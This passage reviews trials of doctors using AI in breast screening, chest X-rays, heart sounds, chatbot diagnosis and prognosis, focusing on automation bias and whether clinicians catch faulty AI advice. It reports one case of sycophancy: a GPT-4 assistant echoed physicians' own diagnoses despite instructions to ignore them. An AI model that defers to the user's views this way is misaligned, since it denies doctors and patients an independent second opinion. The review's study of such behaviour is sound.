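3. The radiologist sees the score from the start and reads the images. For scores of 8 to 10 she then switches on marks that highlight suspicious spots.
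4. She clears the woman or recalls her for further tests, if necessary after a meeting in which two radiologists reassess the case. Her instructions are to recall anyone in the top 1% of risk unless the finding is obviously false.

Holding back the AI's marks is a mild form of cognitive forcing, although by then the score has already shaped the radiologist's expectations. Lång and colleagues intended the score to do this. They hoped that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms if they knew cancer was rare among the mammograms they were reading, and miss fewer cancers if they knew it was common. Radiologists should use the score, because it changes the probability of cancer they start from. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, screening found cancer in one in 14 women with a score of 10, one in 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and about one in 5,000 with a score of 7 or below.

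The full trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to two radiologists without AI. The 16 radiologists, most with more than five years' experience, rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers, recalls and workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. These cover interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

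| Outcome | AI-supported (53,043 women) | Two radiologists, no AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44% less reading and almost the same number of false positives. This is a strong result because the comparison is with the unassisted reading that Swedish women actually get.

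The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. Their rate with AI was 0.88 times that of the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met this criterion. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the lower rate could be due to chance. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues as acknowledging that the trial was not large enough to show superiority.

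Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Some were presumably caught a round early, which is the purpose of screening. Others may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have harmed the woman, and these raise measured sensitivity just as useful detections do. The findings from Hernström and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because many of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours and none were low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the type most associated with overdiagnosis. But as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

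The radiologists did not always follow the software. In the interim analysis, it put 490 women in the top 1% of risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall nearly all of them but recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have increased total recalls by 35%. The interim analysis could not show whether the radiologists were right to clear all 301, because it could not count cancers that surfaced later.

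MASAI tested the sorting, the visible score and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the benefit. Hernström and colleagues mention Swedish and Hungarian studies that added AI in other ways and found only 4–5% more cancers, possibly because the software or workflow differed. The trial also had no group read by AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists with AI did better than the AI would have done alone. Radiologists at a single centre, most of them experienced, did all the reading.

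Lång and colleagues worry that proof of safety could make radiologists rely too much on the tool over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows radiologists who used AI in routine practice to look for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Their disagreement with the AI fell sharply and then levelled off, which fits either learning or growing automation bias. They also accepted the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones.

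### Weighing a probability on chest X-rays

Dratsch suggested that showing the AI's confidence might make radiologists less likely to follow its errors. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, showing radiologists the AI's probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists judged X-rays of past Stanford patients. Sometimes they saw only the image, and sometimes they also got the AI's probability for each abnormality, the patient's clinical history, or both. They moved a slider to show how likely each abnormality was and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers counted an abnormality as present if five chest specialists, on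 average, gave it a probability above 50%.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its output did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did, bringing their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. The radiologists had seen 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand, and only 16% called it inaccurate in a survey afterwards. They also used it, as their estimates were 18% closer to the AI's when they could see its output.

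The average conceals two opposite effects. The AI helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when its probability was somewhere in the middle. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues model how a radiologist combines the two sources:

log(final odds) = *d* × log(odds from her own reading) + *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

Odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the information the AI adds to her own reading. The radiologists had estimated values of *d* = 0.88 and *b* = 0.26, so they gave the AI far too little weight.

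Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's output is four times as likely when the abnormality is present as when it is absent. If that evidence is entirely new to her, she should raise her estimate to even odds, or 50%. With the estimated weights, she raises it only to about 30%.

But the AI and the radiologist are looking at the same X-ray. The cloudy patch that led her to say 20% may also have raised the AI's output, in which case the output adds no new information and she should stay at 20%. According to the model, she moves to 30% anyway because she treats the two readings as independent. Agarwal and colleagues find that this second mistake causes the harm, because double counting can move her estimate in the wrong direction, while underweighting alone only moves it too little in the right one. When the AI gave a probability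 between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, while correctly combining the two readings would have lowered them.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which compares these data with a new experiment, also finds that people gave the AI too little weight. This is compatible with the mammography experiment, where radiologists followed bad suggestions much of the time, because a radiologist can give a good tool too little weight overall and still do worse with it in the cases where it is wrong.

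### Dividing the cases

If radiologists with the AI do no better than radiologists without it, there is little point in having both judge every case. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ask who should handle each case: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the AI's output. They choose based on the AI's predicted probability, weighing the harm from errors against the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice is the AI alone or the radiologist alone. Broadly, the AI can settle the cases where it is confident, and a radiologist should read the uncertain ones without seeing an AI score that is likely to mislead her. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI.

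In Knowable Magazine, Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz gives the usual objection to replacing radiologists with AI. Even if an AI finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%, the radiologists would catch some of the 5% that the AI misses. The experiment supports this, since an ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate than the AI alone. But a hospital gets this benefit only if its radiologists also accept the AI's right answers, and on average the radiologists in the experiment did not combine the AI's answers with their own judgment well enough to benefit.

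A stronger objection is that some radiologists do improve with the AI, as 48% did in the experiment. Neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted who would improve, but radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. Hospitals might be able to train radiologists to judge their own accuracy better, in which case dividing the cases would make up for poor training and need not be permanent.

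The measure of accuracy is also open to question. Cancers in MASAI could be checked against biopsies, but "correct" here means agreement with five specialists, who may all be wrong together. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other definitions, but all of them rest on radiologists' opinions. The AI was also given only the image. A system that used the clinical history as well might outperform the radiologist on some of the cases where the radiologist now does better.

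### What each role lets the radiologist correct

A radiologist who gets a suggestion on every image can correct any of the AI's errors, but every suggestion can also sway her. Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of a radiology company, tells Knowable Magazine that managers should track how often each radiologist agrees with the tool, and talk to anyone who accepts 99 results in 100 from a tool that is 95% accurate. Tracking agreement would catch the most obvious overreliance, but it would miss a radiologist who disagrees with 5% of the results but not the 5% that are wrong.

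When an AI sorts cases by risk score before they are read, a radiologist still sees every image, but the score determines how much scrutiny each one gets. A cancer with a low score goes to a single reader, who has good reason to expect a normal image. If she misses it, the programme learns of the error only when the cancer is diagnosed later, so someone has to track interval cancers by risk score.

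A radiologist who reads only the cases that the AI does not handle can't correct its errors in the rest. By a rough estimate from MASAI's interim figures, letting the AI alone clear every examination with a score of 7 or below would have spared radiologists about 30,000 of their 46,000 readings, but screening would have missed 6 of the 244 cancers it found. The AI would also have had no information about symptoms. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls resulted from a symptom the woman had reported, such as a lump.

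Radiologists find about one cancer in every 5,000 examinations with a low AI score. At 50 examinations an hour, the pace Lång and colleagues assume, that takes about 100 hours of reading. A programme short of radiologists might reasonably use those hours elsewhere, but it would then need another way to notice if the AI began to miss more cancers. The obvious way is to have radiologists read a random sample of the images the AI cleared, but because so few contain cancer, the sample would have to be very large.

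## Doctors given faulty AI advice: heart sounds and chatbot diagnoses

An AI tool that worked well when a hospital bought it can go wrong later if an update introduces a fault or the mix of patients changes. The hospital then depends on its doctors to notice. Researchers can test whether they do by making the AI's advice wrong on purpose. The mammography experiment did this, and in a newer experiment the AI gets worse while the doctors are using it.

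### A heart-sound AI that breaks down

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 48 people listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Abnormal recordings contained a murmur or similar noise. The paper calls all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors.

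The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. They set its answers by hand, so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was broken.

| | First ten recordings | Last ten recordings |
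|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 90% | 0% |
| Joint accuracy of participants and AI | 81% | 58% |
| Participants' confidence in their answers (1 to 5) | 3.39 | 3.04 |
| Participants' trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.03 |

The participants did worse than the AI alone in the first block. In the other three, they did better than the AI alone, so they caught some of its errors, but worse than without its help. The unassisted baseline comes from 24 participants who classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer. Their first answers were about equally accurate in all four blocks, so neither tiredness nor harder recordings is likely to explain the decline.

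Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, though 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust fell only to "neutral", the middle of the scale, although the AI was by then wrong every time. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to spot a malfunction because they can track results across many patients.

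A real malfunction could be harder to notice than this one, because it might be subtle or come and go. But a doctor at work has the patient in front of her and can order another test if the AI's answer seems odd.

### Why judging first did not help

The other 24 participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. In the last block, they got 65% right, compared with 52% for the participants who judged first. Schlicker and colleagues had expected them to do worse, since a doctor who already knows the AI's answer may listen for sounds that confirm it. Judging first, a form of cognitive forcing, should prevent this.

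The gap is only slightly more than one recording in ten. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 27 percentage points. Judging first may therefore have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

The last block also shows how the method failed. The AI was wrong about every recording and there were only two possible answers, so participants who changed their first answer to match the AI's always replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Cognitive forcing is meant for doctors who don't assess the evidence themselves, but these participants had listened to the heart and entered the correct answer before they switched.

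It was reasonable for a doctor to change her answer, given what the researchers had told her. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on her own. She believes that the AI is right 96% of the time and that its mistakes are unrelated to hers. When they disagree, she should expect the AI to be right six times out of seven. Entering her own answer first does not change those odds.

Only the number of disagreements with the AI could have warned such a doctor. She would expect to disagree on about two recordings in ten. In the experiment she would have disagreed on two or three in the first block, four or five in the second, five in the third and eight in the fourth. The warning became obvious only near the end, and even then a disagreement did not show whether she or the AI was wrong.

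### Did the doctors doubt themselves first?

Schlicker and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Participants who judged first became less confident in their first answers, although those answers did not become less accurate, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively conclude that the 96% figure led these participants to question their own judgement before they questioned the tool.

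A doctor who believes the 96% accuracy figure and disagrees with the AI on half of the recordings has to conclude that she is right only about half the time. She would then probably lose confidence in her own judgment but continue to trust the AI.

The evidence that confidence fell sooner than trust is thin. The fall in confidence was statistically detectable by the third block, and the fall in trust only by the fourth. But trust ratings varied about twice as much between participants as confidence ratings, and the researchers asked about trust only twice per block but about confidence after every recording. The fall in trust would therefore have taken longer to detect even if both had fallen at the same speed. By the last block, trust and confidence in the final answer had fallen by almost the same amount, 0.37 and 0.35 points.

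A fall in confidence does not show that self-doubt made anyone switch answers. A better test would be whether participants gave up their first answers more often on the recordings where they felt least sure. Schlicker and colleagues have made their data public, so others can run this test.

Confidence can also rise without good reason. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 comparison of experienced and inexperienced clinicians, participants diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the AI switched on, whether or not it was right. Doctors' confidence was not a good guide in either experiment to whether the AI had misled them.

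### Chatbot advice with planted errors

The heart-sound AI gave a one-word answer. A chatbot also explains its reasoning, which can make a mistake more persuasive but gives the doctor more to check. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested how well 44 physicians in Pakistan could do this checking (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included practice in writing prompts and critically evaluating a chatbot's output.

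The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual sources. Half of them got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
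| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The reasoning score covers the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Three physicians did the scoring without knowing who had received which advice.

Half of the second group's advice was still good, so these averages understate the harm from each error. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the planted errors lowered scores on each of the other three by about 28 points. Using the chatbot was also optional. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still.

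The trial doesn't show whether the training course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also didn't measure how physicians performed without a chatbot, so the group that scored 73% with partly corrupted advice might have scored higher or lower unaided.

### Bad advice or machine advice?

Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of bad information in general, not a bias specific to machines. A physician might do just as badly after wrong advice from a consultant or a mistaken lab report. The trial can't rule this out, because both groups got their advice from the same chatbot.

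To settle the question, researchers would need another group that gets identical wrong advice but believes an experienced colleague wrote it. If physicians follow the errors more often when they think the advice comes from an AI, there is a bias towards machines, but if the rates are equal, the reply is right. A further group given no advice would show how many of the mistakes physicians would have made anyway.

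In an older experiment with a similar design, *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians in the US and Canada eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the physicians believed it came from an AI and half from an experienced radiologist. Each physician received correct advice in six cases and wrong advice in two.

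Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and physicians in internal and emergency medicine were about 38 points more accurate. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI or a colleague made no significant difference to accuracy in either group, but radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it.

This supports Zwaan and colleagues, with two reservations. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't separate errors the advice caused from errors physicians would have made anyway on hard X-rays. The label may also matter in other conditions. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reused the materials with only correct advice, and physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI.

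If the reply is right, a course on the weaknesses of chatbots addresses only part of the problem, because physicians would need practice in checking advice from any source. But hospitals would still have a problem with software, because it can offer an opinion on every case before physicians have looked at it. Physicians usually ask a colleague only after looking at the case themselves, as Gaube, Suresh and colleagues point out. Faulty software can also give the same bad advice across a whole hospital, which no single consultant could do.

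Gaube, Suresh and colleagues also found large differences between individuals. About 28% of the radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice, and another 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times. Experience and attitudes to AI did not reliably predict which radiologists would fall into each group. Each person received only two wrong suggestions, so some of the difference is luck, but a hospital that relies on the average physician's ability to catch errors will have some physicians who catch very few.

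### Colour signals for doubtful advice

A better display might help physicians catch errors that they miss despite training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes the Pakistani team's plan for a follow-up trial. Fifty physicians with at least 10 hours of chatbot training would diagnose six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of them containing planted errors. This time both groups would get the errors, and one group would also get two cues.

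The first cue is ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, which appears above the recommendation. The second is a colour. Three chatbot models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each state how confident they are in the recommendation, and the display shows:

- red if their average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy;
- orange if it is above that accuracy but below 100%;
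- green if all three are 100% confident.

The two cues should work differently. The accuracy figure is the same for every case, so a physician can't use it to identify which three recommendations contain errors. At most it makes her more cautious about all six, and she will then correct more errors but also discard more right answers.

Such figures can also encourage people to keep relying on a tool after it becomes unreliable, as happened in the heart-sound experiment, where participants were shown the AI's 96% accuracy. Accuracy on standard test questions is weak evidence of how a tool performs on a particular hospital's patients, or after it has broken down.

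The colours could do better because they vary from case to case, but they help only if the three models are less confident about wrong recommendations than about right ones. That may happen more readily in the trial than on a ward, because the researchers planted the errors by hand. Another model may well detect a flaw inserted into sound reasoning, but it is less likely to detect a mistake it would have made itself. Green also requires complete confidence from all three models, so many sound recommendations could appear in orange.

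One group of physicians gets both cues, so a better score in that group would not show which cue had helped. To separate their effects, the trial would need one group with the accuracy figure alone and another with the colours alone. Both groups do get identical advice, which fixes one weakness of the first trial, because a difference in scores would reflect how physicians handle the errors rather than whether they receive any.

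### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

Much of the case for having people make their own judgment before seeing AI advice comes from an experiment with lay people. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

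Taken together, the three forms of cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that cognitive forcing made people rely less on the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones. Any general call for caution has this drawback.

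The evidence from more specialised tasks is less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) showed 19 veterinary radiologists AI advice either before or after they made a provisional decision. Those who decided first found the advice less useful. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced.

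In the largest recent trial of whether doctors should see a chatbot's analysis before or after giving their own, seeing it first worked slightly better. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians, 39 of them residents, up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the chatbot's analysis before answering. The other answered first, using Google or medical references if they liked, then pasted their answers into the chatbot and revised them. In both groups, the chatbot could compare the doctor's analysis with its own and criticise each.

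| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Seeing the AI first had a clearer advantage of 9 points on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient. That estimate is still imprecise, with an interval of 1 to 16 points, and Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory.

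The AI in this trial outperformed the unassisted physicians, and its advice contained no planted errors. Under those conditions, physicians do better by moving towards the AI's answer, so an order of consultation that encourages this will look good. Among physicians who answered before consulting the AI, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted it and fell in 12. The trial provides little evidence about what happens when the AI is badly wrong.

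The chatbot study also revealed a problem that the heart-sound AI could not have had. When the physician answered first, the chatbot could read her diagnoses, and its analysis tended to agree with them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of hers in 48% of cases when she had answered first, compared with 3% when it had gone first, despite instructions to disregard her answers. Judging first may therefore protect the physician's opinion from the AI's influence but still leave her without an independent second opinion. A simple remedy would be for the chatbot to analyse the case in a separate session, before it receives her answer, and show her the result afterwards.

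The main recent evidence on the other side is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Columbia University. In it, 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians each judged 12 photographs of skin conditions. The lay people decided whether a mole was a melanoma, while the physicians named the disease. Everyone judged each photograph twice. Half of each group judged first without the AI's suggestion and again after seeing it. The other half saw the suggestion before their first judgement, then reconsidered with it hidden.

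Showing the AI's answer first made no significant difference to final accuracy among lay people or physicians, but it did seem to affect deference. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if all their correct answers were on images that the AI also got right. Among lay people, showing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential participants by about 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who also got a written explanation from a language model.

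In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the study, Xu describes this as "particularly strong deference". The groups were too small to give much confidence in that finding. The physicians were split across eight versions of the experiment, with about 19 in each, so 19 percentage points is about four people. The preprint's abstract claims that showing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. The abstract of the version published in August 2026, which Stanford University reproduces, says only that doing so "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

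The measure also works poorly for the physicians, who put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time without the AI. A physician with that accuracy who never looked at the AI's answers would have about a 78% chance of misdiagnosing both of two images that the AI got wrong, and so could be counted as deferring to it.

The same low baseline weakens the study's more reassuring result, that wrong suggestions barely reduced the physicians' accuracy, because their accuracy had almost no room to fall. With the AI, they put the right disease first about 33% of the time, although the AI was right on roughly 79% of the images. Their apparent resistance to bad advice was probably due in part to relying too little on the AI even when it was right.

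None of these three trials found that doctors' final decisions were more accurate when they made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. There is still a reason to judge first, because it gives the hospital a record of what the doctor thought unaided, but it takes longer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who followed the instructions took 723 seconds per case when they answered first, compared with 631 otherwise.

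### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

The doctors in these experiments had little way to learn which of the AI's answers were wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruited 223 self-reported physicians online and gave them much better evidence. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as hardly sensitive. The physicians chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

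The patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

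| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled hardly sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug that works equally for all** | | |
| Share who got the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Rated effectiveness (right answer: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| **Drug that does not work** | | |
| Share who got the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness (right answer: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments and still believed them after 60 patients. In the second experiment, the drug's true effectiveness was 50 points lower, but the ratings fell by only 2 and 4 points, which suggests that the rating of 51 was accurate only by coincidence. The physicians' beliefs about the drug seem to have depended mostly on the labels and very little on their patients' outcomes.

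Following the AI's labels also made them look correct. Based on the doses physicians chose in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. The gap arose because physicians withheld a useful drug from many of the others, but anyone who compared only the recovery rates would conclude that the AI was right. To see the error, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients under each label. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients, which left each physician only about three untreated ones to compare.

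In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians to rate the AI's reliability. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5. Physicians who gave higher ratings did not follow the AI's labels significantly more, so trust ratings were again a poor guide to reliance.

The physicians may have been sensible to follow the labels at first. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and a real patient's history would have given them other information to use. These reasons excuse the early doses better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

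The experiments also had no group that got the same labels from a human source, so they do not settle Zwaan and colleagues' objection. An earlier version by the same team gives the objection some indirect support. Its anonymous internet volunteers made the same mistakes, even though the study did not explicitly present the classification as an AI's.

Berger and colleagues suggested that feedback could help people learn when to distrust an AI. These physicians got feedback after every decision, but they learned only whether the patient had recovered, not whether the AI's label was right. To find that out, they would have had to give the drug to more of the patients the AI advised against treating and withhold it from more of the others, which a doctor can rarely justify outside a clinical trial.

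## How a prediction is worded: cancer prognoses, emergency calls and image explanations

The physicians treating the invented disease saw a label for each patient and no number. A developer can express the same prediction as a percentage, a comparison with other patients, a warning or an instruction. The wording can affect only what people believe or, sometimes, only what they do.

### A prognosis in three wordings

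Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, surveyed 51 US oncologists who treat lung cancer. Each read three invented cases of advanced lung cancer. For each, they estimated how many months the patient would live and said whether they would refer her to palliative care, which relieves symptoms and distress, and whether they would start advance care planning, a discussion of the treatment she would want if she became sicker. They then saw the same case with a one-sentence prediction from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again. The prediction had three wordings, and each oncologist saw all three, each with a different patient.

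| Wording | Example | Accurate estimates | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | – | 54.9% | – |
| Comparison | "in comparison to your entire panel, she has an intermediate prognosis" | 56.8% | +2.0 (−11.1 to 15.0) |
| Range | "her life expectancy is 18 to 24 months" | 82.3% | +27.4 (16.8 to 38.1) |
| Both | The range, then the comparison | 88.2% | +33.4 (23.9 to 42.8) |

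An estimate counted as accurate if it was within a third of a benchmark, which the researchers took from a published index and adjusted with advice from specialists. They built the algorithm's range around the same benchmark. For a patient with a benchmark of 21 months, the algorithm gave 18 to 24 months, and any answer from 14 to 28 counted as accurate, so an oncologist who copied any number from the algorithm's range was counted as accurate. The gain of 27 points shows that oncologists relied on a correct prediction when they could use it, but it is weak evidence of how they would handle a wrong one.

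The comparison gave them no number to use. Its meaning also depends on which patients the doctor treats. A patient with an intermediate prognosis among one doctor's lung cancer patients might have a poor one among the patients of a colleague who mostly treats early breast cancer. A comparison is more useful for deciding whom to see first.

### Why better estimates left decisions unchanged

The oncologists' recommendations hardly changed, however the prediction was worded. Seeing the prediction changed roughly two of their 153 answers about planning (1.3%) and roughly one of 153 about palliative care (0.7%).

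One reason is that a better estimate changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold for that decision. An oncologist who refers everyone she expects to live less than a year will make the same referral whether she expects eight months or five. The case with the worst prognosis also left little room for change, because 98% had already recommended planning and 94% palliative care.

In the case with the best prognosis, only 43% of oncologists had recommended palliative care. But guidelines recommend it for all such patients, however long they are likely to live, so inaccurate survival estimates don't explain the low rate. An oncologist who reserves palliative care for the last months of life has no reason to refer a patient who is predicted to live about three years. Parikh and colleagues suggest that some oncologists may also have stuck to the decisions they had just made, or worried about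 limited time and staff.

Risk estimates alone can change decisions when the choice is close. Duijzer, de Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the VTE-PREDICT calculator on clinicians' decision making in fictional patients*, asked 93 clinicians whether six patients who had had a blood clot should stay on blood thinners, which prevent clots but cause bleeding. One group decided without risk estimates, then saw each patient's predicted risks of clotting and bleeding and changed 35% of their decisions. Decisions changed most often for two women with five-year bleeding risks of 22% and 15%, usually towards shorter treatment.

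A second group saw the risks from the start, and its decisions did not differ significantly overall from the first group's unaided ones. For the woman with the 22% risk, the first group's revised decisions differed from the second group's, although both groups had the same information. Being asked twice may have prompted some clinicians to change their answers. The oncologists' result is more convincing because they also answered twice and still changed almost nothing.

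### Predictions joined to prompts

An earlier trial in Pennsylvania did change oncologists' behavior. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, studied 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine cancer clinics. Software estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. The researchers wanted to increase serious illness conversations, in which clinicians ask patients about their goals and the treatment they want.

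Every Thursday, clinicians got an email showing how many of these conversations they had held and how that compared with their colleagues. It linked to a list of up to six high-risk patients due the following week, described as patients who might benefit from a conversation. On the morning of each visit, clinicians who hadn't opted out got a text message reminding them to consider one. The clinics started in random order, so those still waiting served as the comparison. Clinicians held conversations at 3.6% of visits with high-risk patients before the emails and texts began and 15.2% after.

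Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* that the increase lasted, with conversation rates after 40 weeks of 3.4% without the programme and 13.5% with it. The share of dying patients who received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Hospice use, intensive care and deaths in hospital did not detectably change.

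The trial can't show which part of the programme worked, because no group got reminders without predictions. Clinicians had already received weekly emails comparing them with colleagues for about a year, so comparison alone was probably not enough. Conversations also became more common with patients the software had not flagged, rising from 0.9% of visits to 3.0%, so part of the effect did not depend on identifying the right patients.

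Parikh's oncologists recommended planning in 82% of invented cases before they saw any prediction, whereas clinicians in Pennsylvania initially recorded a conversation at about 4% of visits with high-risk patients. Some gap is to be expected, because a patient who should have the conversation need not have it at every visit, and the trial excluded patients who had already had one. Still, the gap suggests that many oncologists approved of these conversations but put them off. A reminder on the morning of the visit can help with that, but a more accurate prognosis may not.

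Reliance also varied between clinicians. According to Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations*, Parikh said that most of the increase came from a small number of physicians who "really bought into the intervention". Others doubted that the patients on their lists were at high risk. The threshold may explain some of this doubt, since "high risk" meant at least a 10% chance of dying within 180 days. By the end of the study, 35% of high-risk patients had died, compared with 3% of the rest. The software had separated the groups well, but a doctor who took "high risk" to mean "probably dying" would have seen many false alarms.

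### An instruction or a flag

Prompts are riskier when the prediction behind them is biased. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues had 438 clinicians and 516 lay people read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought he might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether they described him as white or African-American and whether they mentioned that he was Muslim.

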